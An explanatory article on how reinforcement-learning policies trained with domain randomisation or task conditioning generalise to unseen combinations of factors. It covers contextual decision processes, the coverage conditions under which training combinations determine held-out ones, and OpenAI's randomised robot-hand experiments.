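# Domain randomisation and task-conditioned reinforcement learning: how far policies generalise to unseen combinations of factors

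## Policies, factors and the tests of generalisation

Domain randomisation and task conditioning are reinforcement learning methods for training a single policy to act well under many conditions. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In domain randomisation, researchers train the policy in simulated environments and draw properties such as friction or lighting at random for each attempt. In task conditioning, they train it on many tasks and include a task descriptor among its inputs, which can be a code, a goal or a sentence that identifies the current task. Both methods address the tendency of policies to perform worse when conditions change. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, a problem the field had long considered solved, and its performance dropped badly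 when they changed gravity or the pendulum's length.

Conditions usually differ in several respects at once. Each respect is a factor, and each setting of it is a factor value. For a robot that handles plates or mugs with a long or short arm, the factors are object type and arm length. If training includes plates with each arm length but mugs with only the long arm, the mug with the short arm is a held-out combination, because both of its values appeared in training but never together. Whether a policy copes with such combinations depends on how it was trained, what it receives as input and how the factors affect which action is right.

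### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. At each time step the policy received the state, 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck, and produced an action, seven target angles for the joints. The simulator then computed the next state and a reward of 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. One run of this loop is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. If the puck takes 40 steps to arrive and then stays there, the return is −40.

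The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the aim is to find the π with the highest expected return. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to raise the expected return. The network is not given the correct action, unlike in training on demonstrations, where it learns to reproduce recorded behaviour.

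### Many environments in one model

An ordinary Markov decision process describes one environment. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends this to a family of environments by adding a context c, which stays fixed within an episode and determines how the environment behaves. Its example is a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and device, and whose operator often has to infer the kind of visitor from the clicks. A contextual Markov decision process is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts and M assigns a Markov decision process M(c) to each context c. These processes share the states S and actions A, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may differ. When there are several factors, each context is a combination of values, one per factor.

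Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different version, which they take from Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Here the context is a component of the state that cannot change during an episode, and a separate observation function settles whether the agent receives it. Hallak and his co-authors had advised against folding the context into the state, because states with different contexts never connect and the larger model obscures what they have in common. The later version has a practical advantage, though: it covers hidden and visible contexts with one definition. It also adds a probability p(c) for each context, which gives the objective

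J(π) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c),

where J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c and the sum runs over all contexts (for continuous factors it becomes an integral). Training uses one set of contexts and testing another. The test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the test contexts. This remains the common frame: *Before We Adapt* (2026) still sorts methods by whether the agent observes the context or has to infer it.

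### The two routes in this notation

The idea behind domain randomisation is that, with enough variety in the simulator, reality may look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. In reinforcement learning, the same idea means drawing the context c from p(c) at the start of each episode and maximising J(π). The context is usually hidden from the policy, which then has the form π(a | s).

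A conditioned policy has the form π(a | s, c). The objective is the same average, but the network can respond differently to the same state in different contexts. The most common context is a goal g, which changes the reward but not the physics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each episode begins by sampling a starting state and a goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the policy receives it at every step.

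The universal value function approximator is an influential early form of task conditioning. A value function V(s) estimates the return an agent can expect from state s. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced it with V(s, g), one network for all goals. In one version, the network takes the state and goal joined as one input. In another, two separate networks turn the state and the goal into short lists of numbers, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the lists into a value. Schaul and colleagues laid out the known values in a table with a row per state and a column per goal, and left some cells empty. The second design could fill in many of the empty cells, inferring values for states and goals that had never occurred together. This worked because the table's structure was simple enough to capture with a few numbers per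 row and column. The true values were given for the filled cells, so the experiment tested recombination without trial-and-error learning.

Peng and colleagues used both routes in one system, drawing a goal and a set of physical parameters for every episode. The policy received the goal but not the 95 randomised parameters, since nobody would be able to read them off the real robot. These parameters included the masses of the arm's links, the puck's friction and the height of the table.

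### What each objective rewards

*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example in which hiding the context lowers the return. Context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the two contexts are equally likely and the context stays fixed for ten steps. A policy that neither sees the context nor remembers earlier steps has an expected return of 5, whatever actions it takes. A policy that remembers its first action and reward can work out the context after one step, which raises the expected return to as much as 9.5. A policy that receives the context as input can get 10.

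J(π) averages over contexts, so it can hide large differences between them. Always choosing action 0 yields 10 in one context and nothing in the other, while tossing a coin yields about 5 in both, yet J(π) is the same for both policies. If context 1 came up in 90 per cent of episodes, the best memoryless policy would earn nothing in context 0. The "compromise" that domain randomisation produces may therefore work tolerably everywhere or sacrifice performance in the rarer conditions.

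Benjamins and colleagues state the general result that, for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or an agent can reach a conflict state in both where the best actions differ. A policy optimal in every context is therefore guaranteed to exist only if it can depend on the context. How much this matters depends on the problem. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, consider an agent that must reach a circular goal region whose position is the context. If the possible regions overlap, an agent without the context can head for the overlap and lose very little, but if they are separate, it has to visit them in turn.

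*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compared domain randomisation, a policy with the context as input, and an agent with memory on simulated control tasks, with scores scaled to run from about 0 to 1. In some tasks only quantities such as gravity or motor strength varied, so one behaviour could work in every context. On these tasks, domain randomisation and the policy with context both scored 0.71, and the agent with memory scored 0.73. In other tasks the contexts conflicted, for instance because the same motor command pushed in opposite directions. Domain randomisation fell to 0.41 on these, as the theory predicts for a policy with neither memory nor context, while the policy with context scored 0.74 and the agent with memory 0.73. The agent with memory used a different learning algorithm and a much larger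 network, so its result does not isolate the effect of memory.

However, Biedenkapp describes supplying the context as "no silver bullet". Benjamins and colleagues found that it made training faster and more stable for a simulated walker in a medium of varying viscosity, but did not meaningfully change mean performance on a pendulum of varying length. Moreover, the optimality result concerns only which policies exist, not what a trained network does with a context it has never received.

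Ghosh and colleagues show that an unfamiliar context can act like a hidden one even when the agent can observe it. In their experiment the context was a picture of a piece of clothing, and the agent had to guess its label, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it was right. The picture determines the label, so on the training pictures the best policy needs no memory. On new pictures, when the trained policy guessed wrongly, it kept repeating the same guess. A variant that tried the next most likely label after each wrong guess performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. Memory can thus help at test time even when training gives the policy no reason to use it. The robot hand discussed below is a practical case of adaptation through memory.

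### Why invariance suits wall colour and not the goal

Randomisation often aims at invariance, meaning the same behaviour whatever value a factor takes. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) formalise this as finding a representation of the agent's observations on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in all training environments. Such a rule can exist only if the right action does not depend on the factor that the representation discards.

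For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a seven-cell corridor with red or blue walls and a goal at the left or right end. Wall colour never affects the best move, so a policy that ignores it performs just as well and should also work with green walls. The best move does depend on where the goal is. With the goal as input, the agent always arrives in three steps. Without it, an agent with memory has to try one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes three or nine steps, six on average. An agent without memory can't search this way. If it always moves right, it never finds a goal on the left, and if it chooses randomly between the available moves in each cell, it needs 27 steps on average.

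In the corridor, the two factors can also be correlated during training. If the walls are always red when the goal is on the left and blue when it is on the right, the policy can steer by colour and ignore the task descriptor. This shortcut fails when a red corridor has its goal on the right. Sampling the colour independently of the goal removes the shortcut.

Physical properties resemble the goal more than the wall colour. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that random textures leave the best action unchanged, whereas gravity and friction alter it. In many simulated robot tasks, the observation includes positions and velocities but not accelerations, so the policy cannot tell from a single observation which gravity applies. Irpan and Song propose the two remedies already described: adding the parameter to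 the input or letting the policy use its history.

### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

A test's difficulty depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with friction and gravity. In training, one factor varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1, so the training contexts form two edges of a square on a graph with one factor on each axis. The table lists the survey's test points and the product of friction and gravity at each, which is explained below.

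| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | Friction × gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Interpolation | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

In interpolation, the whole combination lies within the training range. In combinatorial interpolation, each value lies within its own training range but the combination falls outside the range of combinations seen in training. In extrapolation, at least one value lies outside its training range. The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the points inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), but its own examples do not fit this definition. The hull in those examples is a triangle in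 which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, but at the two combinatorial points they add up to only 1 and 1.4, so both points lie outside the hull. The definition by values matches the examples and also works for factors such as "object", whose values have no order and nothing in between.

The last column shows why a held-out combination can be hard even when each of its values is familiar from training. A puck sliding on a level table slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity. In training this product runs from 0.5 to 1. The combination of friction 0.8 and gravity 0.8 is also absent from training, but its product is 0.64, so the puck slides in a familiar way. At 0.5 and 0.5 the product is 0.25, and the puck slides twice as far as any in training that started at the same speed. The two factors interact, so the effect of one on the right action depends on the value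 of the other.

Domain randomisation usually draws each factor independently. If the simulator had drawn friction and gravity this way, each between 0.5 and 1, the training contexts would have filled the whole square, and all four points in the first two classes would have been ordinary interpolation. With continuous factors, almost every test combination is then new in its exact values, but no region of the square is missing from training. A real test of recombination must deliberately leave out a region or particular pairings, so it needs an environment whose factors the experimenter can set individually. The next section discusses coverage, meaning which combinations training must contain.

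Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered factors, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally new values of an unordered factor. They base this ranking on reasoning, and the friction example suggests that it will not hold everywhere. A small step beyond the range of one factor may change the physics less than a new combination of two familiar values.

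### The generalisation gap

A common summary of such tests is the generalisation gap, the expected return on the training contexts minus the expected return on the test contexts. A small gap can result from good generalisation or from poor performance in training. A policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of training episodes and 70 per cent of test episodes has a gap of 20 points. One that succeeds in 30 and 28 per cent has a gap of 2 points but is far less useful, and a policy that acts at random will often have no gap. The gap also changes when the test contexts are inherently easier or harder. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

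Benjamins and colleagues use another measure, the optimality gap, which is the difference between a policy's return and the best return attainable in the same context. They estimate the best return by training a specialist agent on that context alone. They trained one general agent, without access to the context, to balance poles of 64 different lengths on a moving cart, and a specialist for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes. They evaluated the agents on the training lengths, so the generalisation gap was zero by definition.

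## When the combinations seen in training determine the unseen ones

Suppose a robot with either a long or a short arm has to move plates and mugs. Part of the right action is how high to raise the wrist before swinging the arm sideways. In training, the policy has learned this height for three of the four combinations of arm and object.

| | Long arm | Short arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 10 cm | 14 cm |
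| Mug | 16 cm | ? |

If the effects of the two factors add, the short arm needs 4 cm more whatever it carries, and the missing height is 20 cm. If they multiply, the short arm needs 1.4 times the height, and the missing height is 22.4 cm. Both rules fit the three known cells exactly. So does a rule that puts any other number in the fourth cell, because the factors may interact in a way that only this combination reveals. The three cells alone can't determine which rule is correct, whatever the training method. A network's output for the mug and the short arm therefore depends on an assumption about how the factors combine, whether someone designed it in or it arose from the way the network learns.

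### What an additive rule needs

An additive rule for two factors has the form

y(a, b) = μ + α(a) + β(b),

where μ is a baseline and α and β are the effects of the two values. The quantity y could be a motor command in a given state, an expected return, or the score of a trained drone-racing policy on one track with one gate size. Subtracting the known cells from one another gives the missing one: y(mug, short) = y(mug, long) + y(plate, short) − y(plate, long). An interacting rule adds a term γ(a, b) for each pair of values, and the term for the mug and the short arm affects no other cell.

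A factor with n values seems to contribute n unknown effects. But adding 1 to all of them and subtracting 1 from μ changes no prediction, so one effect can be fixed at zero. An additive rule over factors with n₁, n₂, … values therefore has

1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1)

free parameters. Each training combination supplies one equation, so training needs at least this many combinations. One way to reach the minimum is to start from a baseline combination and change one factor at a time.

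Training also has to include the right combinations. For two factors, the training pairs form a graph in which each value is a dot and each pair seen in training is a line between two dots. The training pairs determine the whole additive rule exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two dots. Statisticians have long used this condition, and *Connectedness and optimality in multidimensional designs* (1975) credits the definition by chains to Bose in 1947. Economists use the same graph to separate the effects of teachers from those of students. In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016), two teachers are linked if at least one student has had both.

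*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which concerns leaderboards of AI agents, contains a short proof that the training pairs determine the unseen ones if the graph is connected. If two additive rules agree on every training pair, then along each line the difference between their α effects must cancel the difference between their β effects. Because the lines connect all the dots, all the α differences equal one constant and all the β differences equal its negative. The differences therefore cancel in every pair, seen or unseen, and the two rules make identical predictions. Connectedness is also necessary. If the graph falls into two separate groups, adding 1 to every α in one group and subtracting 1 from every β in the same group changes the predictions for pairs that join the groups without changing any training value.

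### A four-by-four grid

In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected their first demonstrations for a real robot from the diagonal of such a grid, of four textures by four shapes. The objects were transparent cylinders, matt dishes, shiny rods and light-absorbing objects of irregular shape. Every texture and shape appears, but each texture comes with only one shape. If the robot has to grasp the dishes differently from the rods, we cannot tell from these four pairs whether shape or texture is the reason. An additive rule for the grid has seven free parameters, and the diagonal gives only four equations, which are too few to determine them.

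The table compares this diagonal with other possible training sets for a four-by-four grid, assuming that an additive rule holds.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Separate groups in the graph | Parameters left open | Unseen pairs determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Diagonal and three pairs linking neighbours | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| One full row and one full column | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
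| A 3 × 3 block and the opposite corner | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 6 |

Seven well-chosen pairs therefore determine the unseen combinations, while ten badly chosen ones do not. Errors in the training values affect the two sets of seven differently. With a full row and column, three known cells are enough to calculate any unseen one. With the linked diagonal, calculating the cell in the far corner means alternately adding and subtracting all seven known cells, so more errors accumulate.

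Pairs beyond the minimum close loops in the graph, and each loop provides a check on additivity. If additivity holds, the results for the pairs around a loop, alternately added and subtracted, sum to zero. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) gives the number of independent loops as the number of pairs minus the number of factor values plus the number of groups. The block with the opposite corner has four independent loops, so an experimenter could confirm additivity four times inside the block and still know nothing about the unseen pairs that would link it to the corner.

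Xiao and colleagues extended their diagonal step by step, adding pairs on which the policy did badly. Once two opposite corners of a rectangle were in the training set, they treated the other two as covered. This assumes more than additivity, which fixes only the sum of the values at the two missing corners. The assumption worked for the direction of a shadow, split into horizontal and vertical position, probably because a shadow does not change the right grasp. It failed for the position and direction of a lamp. A lamp on the left pointing right lights the object, as does one on the right pointing left, but a lamp on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right does not.

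### Interactions need pairs, triples and more

With more than two factors, the general rule has a baseline and a term for each value, each pair of values, each triple and so on. The order of interaction is the largest number of factors that any necessary term involves. An additive rule has order 1, and a rule with pairwise interactions has order 2.

A pair term enters only the combinations that contain both of its values. If training never includes that pair, the term can take any value without changing the fit. Training must therefore include every pair of values to determine a rule of order 2, and every triple to determine a rule of order 3. Even this coverage is not always enough. Sixteen combinations can include every pair of values from three four-valued factors exactly once, like the orthogonal training set in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026),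 but an unrestricted rule of order 2 for these factors has 1 + 9 + 27 = 37 free parameters, more than sixteen combinations can determine. A policy that succeeds after such training must benefit from weaker interactions or from further assumptions in the network.

In task conditioning, the task descriptor nearly always interacts with the rest of the input. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study a small version of this problem, where the input is a context and two features, and the context specifies which feature decides the answer. They analyse kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. These models approximate neural networks under some conditions. In the paper's setting, similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that,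 on a new combination, such a model can only add up values attached to single components and to groups of components that occurred together in training.

This explains which held-out combinations the model can handle. If two features never appeared together in training but each appeared with each context, the sum of the two context–feature terms can give the right answer. If a context never appeared with one of the features, the necessary term is missing. With only two factors, the model can fit any interaction in its training pairs, but it uses addition for every held-out pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained several kinds of deep image network on tasks that such sums can solve, and found that the sums predicted the networks' responses well.

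Training needs to cover fewer combinations when some factors don't interact. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) uses the example of an image of a peacock eating rice, where the training data include peacocks and a chicken eating rice. If the part of the image that depends on the eating is the same for both birds, a model can reuse it for the peacock. The theorem behind the example requires that, for each part of the data-generating process, the inputs to that part have occurred together somewhere in training. This requirement is easier to satisfy when each part has fewer inputs.

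### What a million random episodes cover

When domain randomisation draws each factor independently, training can cover every pair of values many times while missing most of the full combinations. Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The chance that a given combination never comes up in a million random episodes is (1 − 1/9,765,625)^1,000,000, or about 0.90, so training leaves about 90 per cent of the combinations unseen. But any given pair of values from two different factors comes up in about one episode out of 25, or about 40,000 times.

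| Highest order of interaction, k | Free parameters in the rule | Average number of episodes that show a given set of k values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 761 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8,441 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 320,249 | 320 |
| 6 | 1,180,409 | 64 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.1 |

A policy trained in this way already generalises to new combinations, because most further random draws would give it combinations it has not seen. It can do this if the right action depends mainly on single factors and on interactions among a few factors, which training covers densely. If all interactions among six factors mattered and followed no simpler pattern, a million episodes could not determine the rule, because it would have more free parameters than there are episodes.

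Adding factors shrinks the proportion of combinations seen in training to a tiny fraction, but it does not make a given pair of values rarer. If each of the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised had only five values, there would be about 10⁶⁶ combinations, but a given pair of values for two parameters would still appear in one episode out of 25. Real physical parameters are continuous, which usually helps because similar values of friction or mass tend to require similar actions.

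This coverage depends on drawing the factors independently. If heavy objects always came with high friction, the training set would resemble the diagonal of the grid, however many episodes it contained. Hand-built task sets are often much smaller and lack some pairs, so they pose a harder problem than random draws from a simulator.

### Beyond addition

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

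C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each function φ processes one component z of the input, and C combines the results. If C is a sum, this is the additive rule. A model with the correct C that fits the training distribution provably also fits all recombinations if training meets two coverage conditions. Compositional support means that every component value used in testing also occurs in training. Sufficient support means that the training examples containing a given value together reveal its whole contribution to the output. The proof also assumes some smoothness and one point at which the model's component functions are already correct.

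Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment used pictures of two shapes, one of which could hide part of the other. The second condition fails if the front shape always covers the same part of the rear one. They trained networks to draw the picture from a description of both shapes, mostly keeping one shape near a base setting while the other varied, much like the full row and column in the grid. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A network with C built in scored 0.957 on new pictures of the training kind and 0.951 across all combinations. An ordinary network with about as many parameters scored 0.948 and −0.500 on the same tests. The conditions guarantee success but are not always necessary, since one model succeeded even though it violated the sufficient-support condition. The greater obstacle for robot policies is that C must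 be known, but it is seldom clear in advance how object, arm and goal combine into an action.

Matrix completion replaces the known C with an assumption about the table of values. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, assume the dot-product form of Schaul and colleagues' value functions, with one list of numbers for each row and one for each column. The shortest list length that works is the rank of the table. Split the table into four blocks, of which training covers all but the one at bottom right. If the rank is low enough, the missing block is

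M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂,

where M₁₁⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the top-left block (for a single number other than 0, its reciprocal). With one cell per block and rank 1, this is the multiplicative answer for the mug and the short arm, 16 × 14 / 10 = 22.4 cm.

An additive table has a rank of at most 2, so assuming low rank allows additive rules and some interactions. A 100-by-100 table has 199 free parameters if it is additive and 396 if it is only required to have rank 2, still far fewer than its 10,000 cells. The top-left block must also have the same rank as the whole table. Otherwise, that block lacks information about some feature that affects the missing block, and several completions fit equally well. Simchowitz and colleagues extend the guarantees to tables whose low-rank approximations improve only gradually as the rank increases, which they consider more typical of real data.

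Connectedness matters for richer rules too. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), each task combines two of six modules, which are sets of network weights. Training on the module pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers every module but does not determine how to combine 1 with 6, because the two groups of modules can end up with incompatible internal arrangements. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 removes the ambiguity. Schug and colleagues saw a similar effect when networks learned to predict the value of actions in a grid world whose rewards combined several preferences. Splitting the preferences into separate clusters increased the error on new combinations, although the number of training combinations was about the same.

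Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, show that training tasks disconnected in this way do not determine the unseen combinations for any learner, modular or not. With adequate coverage, they found that ordinary networks generalised to held-out combinations as the number of tasks and the size of the network grew. In one test with 16 modules, R² on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six kinds of task descriptor, including sentences and worked examples. Generalisation was noticeably worse when some modules appeared only rarely in training. Coverage is therefore a matter of degree, and *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of it to replace yes-or-no conditions.

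A policy may not need the complete table. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) examines a multiplicative rule for which a disconnected graph determines some unseen pairs only up to sign. A model could still match two objects to their attributes, because that decision did not depend on the sign. Similarly, a policy has to select the best action, and the training data can determine which action that is without determining the exact value of every action.

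### Undetermined and unlearned answers

A policy can fail on a held-out combination because the training data do not determine the right answer, or because the network has not learned an answer that the data do determine. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) separates these cases in simple linear networks that learn facts about how items relate to one another. In one experiment, networks that had learned two structures with the same relations but no fact linking them correctly answered almost none of 80 questions about how items in one structure related to items in the other. After Rydel added one linking fact and continued training, two-layer networks answered 79.9 correctly on average. Copies that received the same further training without the link answered none correctly.

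In another experiment, the data determined all 16 rules Rydel tested, but single-layer networks took about 4,000 to 21,000 passes through the data to learn them, depending on the rule. Someone who stopped after 10,000 passes could have blamed the missing link for failures that more training would have fixed.

More training does not always correct a model's answers for unseen combinations, even when the training combinations determine them. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a kernel model to add pairs of numbers from −4 to 4, each represented by a symbol. Training included all 17 pairs containing a 0, which are enough to determine the 17 free parameters of an additive rule. The model fitted all 17, but in one version its answers for the other pairs were only two thirds of the correct size, so it gave about 4.7 for 3 + 4. It had learned part of each training sum as specific to that pair, and this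 part did not carry over to other pairs. The researchers found the same shrinkage in deep networks that added numbers shown as images.

Their context task let models take a shortcut by relying on the context alone. In the hardest version, this gave the right answer for two thirds of the training examples. Some kernel models took the shortcut and got every held-out combination wrong, while others with a different depth or activation function got them all right. The deep networks did worse than chance on this version but better than chance on versions where the context was less informative.

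Image generators can need more training combinations than the theoretical minimum. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that two combinations per value can be enough if a network's internal representation is already additive. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), accuracy on held-out combinations of shape and colour was near 40 per cent when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and 100 per cent with six or more. Additional images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that training finds solutions with reusable parts only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Redhardt and colleagues prove that fairly small networks can represent a general solution to their tasks,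 but do not establish when training is guaranteed to find it.

Whether data determine an answer depends on which rules are under consideration. The pictures of two shapes were enough for a network with the correct C built in, but an ordinary network could fit them in many other ways. Diagnosing a failure therefore requires stating a plausible rule for the factors and checking whether the training combinations fix the held-out one under that rule. If they do not, more episodes of the same combinations will not help, and the remedy is a linking combination or a justified stronger assumption. If they do, a different network, longer training or coverage well above the minimum may work. In reinforcement learning, the policy also receives rewards only for the actions it tries, so a combination can appear in thousands of episodes without the policy ever discovering the right actions for it.

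## A robot hand trained in randomised simulation

Early work on domain randomisation mainly varied what a camera sees. Tobin and colleagues trained their object detector by supervised learning, using the object's true position in every simulated image. They varied the textures, lights, camera position and image noise, moved the objects around, and added up to ten distracting objects. The average error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images and 1.5 centimetres on real ones.

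In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They placed a simulated drone at random points in hallways with varying textures, lighting and furniture. From each point they simulated all 1,681 available flight directions for a few steps, and trained a network to predict from a single camera image how well each direction would keep the drone clear of obstacles. The network, trained without any real images, then steered a real drone indoors. The drone had some collisions but did better than the baseline methods.

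### Training the hand

Physics matters more when a robot has to handle objects. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at the AI company OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until the block matched a target orientation. After each success, the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target without success, or reached 50 targets in a row.

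At the start of each simulated episode, the program drew new physical properties and kept them fixed until the episode ended.

| Property | Random change in each episode |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the hand's links | multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping of the joints | multiplied by 0.3 to 3.0 |
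| Strength of the motors' response | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Limits of the joints | normally distributed shift, scale 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | normally distributed shift, scale 0.4 m/s² |

The researchers also added noise to the policy's observations and imitated effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, brief losses of position markers by the tracking system, and small random pushes on the object. A separate vision network learned to estimate the block's position and orientation from images with random cameras, lighting, materials and textures.

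In the training loop, 384 computers repeatedly fetched the latest policy, ran it in randomly drawn environments and sent back the results. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, along with the rotation still needed, and chose one of 11 changes in angle for each of the hand's 20 actuated joints. The reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Another machine adjusted the policy's weights to make actions with better results more likely, helped by a second network that estimated future rewards. Because this second network was needed only during training, it could use information such as joint velocities. The system generated about two years of simulated experience per hour.

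The policy was recurrent, meaning that it carried an internal state from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), with the action drawn from π(a | hₜ).

Here oₜ is the current observation and hₜ is the memory. The policy does not receive the block's mass or friction as input, but the memory can retain evidence about both from how the block responds to the first few movements.

### What happened without randomisation

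Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different parts of the randomisation removed and tested each in ten trials on the real hand. They interleaved the trials, so wear on the robot should have affected all five policies about equally.

| Training environment | Mean targets in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 18.8 | 13 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No random physics | 3.5 | 2 |
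| No imitation of missing effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomisation | 1.1 | 0 |

The fully randomised policy reached between 1 and 50 targets in its ten trials, so the small difference from the policy without observation noise could be due to chance. The other three differences are much larger. Observation noise appeared to matter more when the hand relied on cameras, which are less precise than the tracking system. With cameras, removing the noise lowered the mean from 15.2 targets to 5.9.

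Even the best of these policies did far worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. Randomisation also increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same performance, from about 3 years in a single environment to about 100 years in the randomised ones.

The researchers also compared recurrent policies with policies that had no memory. In simulation, both kinds learned the task equally well and equally fast without randomisation, but the recurrent policy did better with it. On the real hand, the recurrent policy averaged 18.8 targets, while the two memoryless policies averaged 4.7 and 4.6. But the real trials took place at different times, and repairs often changed the robot between them. OpenAI retested the same recurrent policy on altered hardware for its next paper, and it averaged 4.0. The simulation results are therefore better evidence for the value of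 memory than the real-robot comparison.

### Ranges that widen automatically

That next paper was *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). It introduced automatic domain randomisation, which replaces hand-set ranges with ranges that grow as the policy improves. The procedure for training the policy runs as follows:

1. Begin with one environment based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range contains a single value.
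2. In about half of the episodes, draw every factor independently from its current range and train on the result.
3. In the other half, pick one factor at random, fix it at the top or bottom of its range and draw the remaining factors as usual. Record how many targets the policy reaches, and train on these episodes too.
4. After 240 results for one end of one range, take their average. If it is at least 20 targets, move that end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone. Then discard the 240 results and start collecting again.

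Each step changes the limit on the block's size by about 0.3 per cent. The range eventually ran from 4.6 to 6.4 centimetres, which takes roughly 110 more steps outwards than inwards. It extended about 16 per cent either side of the middle, compared with 5 per cent in the hand-set version. The range for gravity widened to 6–14 m/s².

When one range widens, the policy trains on its new values combined with all values of the other factors, so the procedure does not deliberately hold out any combination. But step 4 evaluates one factor at a time and averages over the rest, which can hide an interaction. Suppose the policy reaches 25 targets with the heaviest block except when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range, where it reaches none. The average is 22.5, so the mass range widens even though the policy fails with heavy, slippery blocks.

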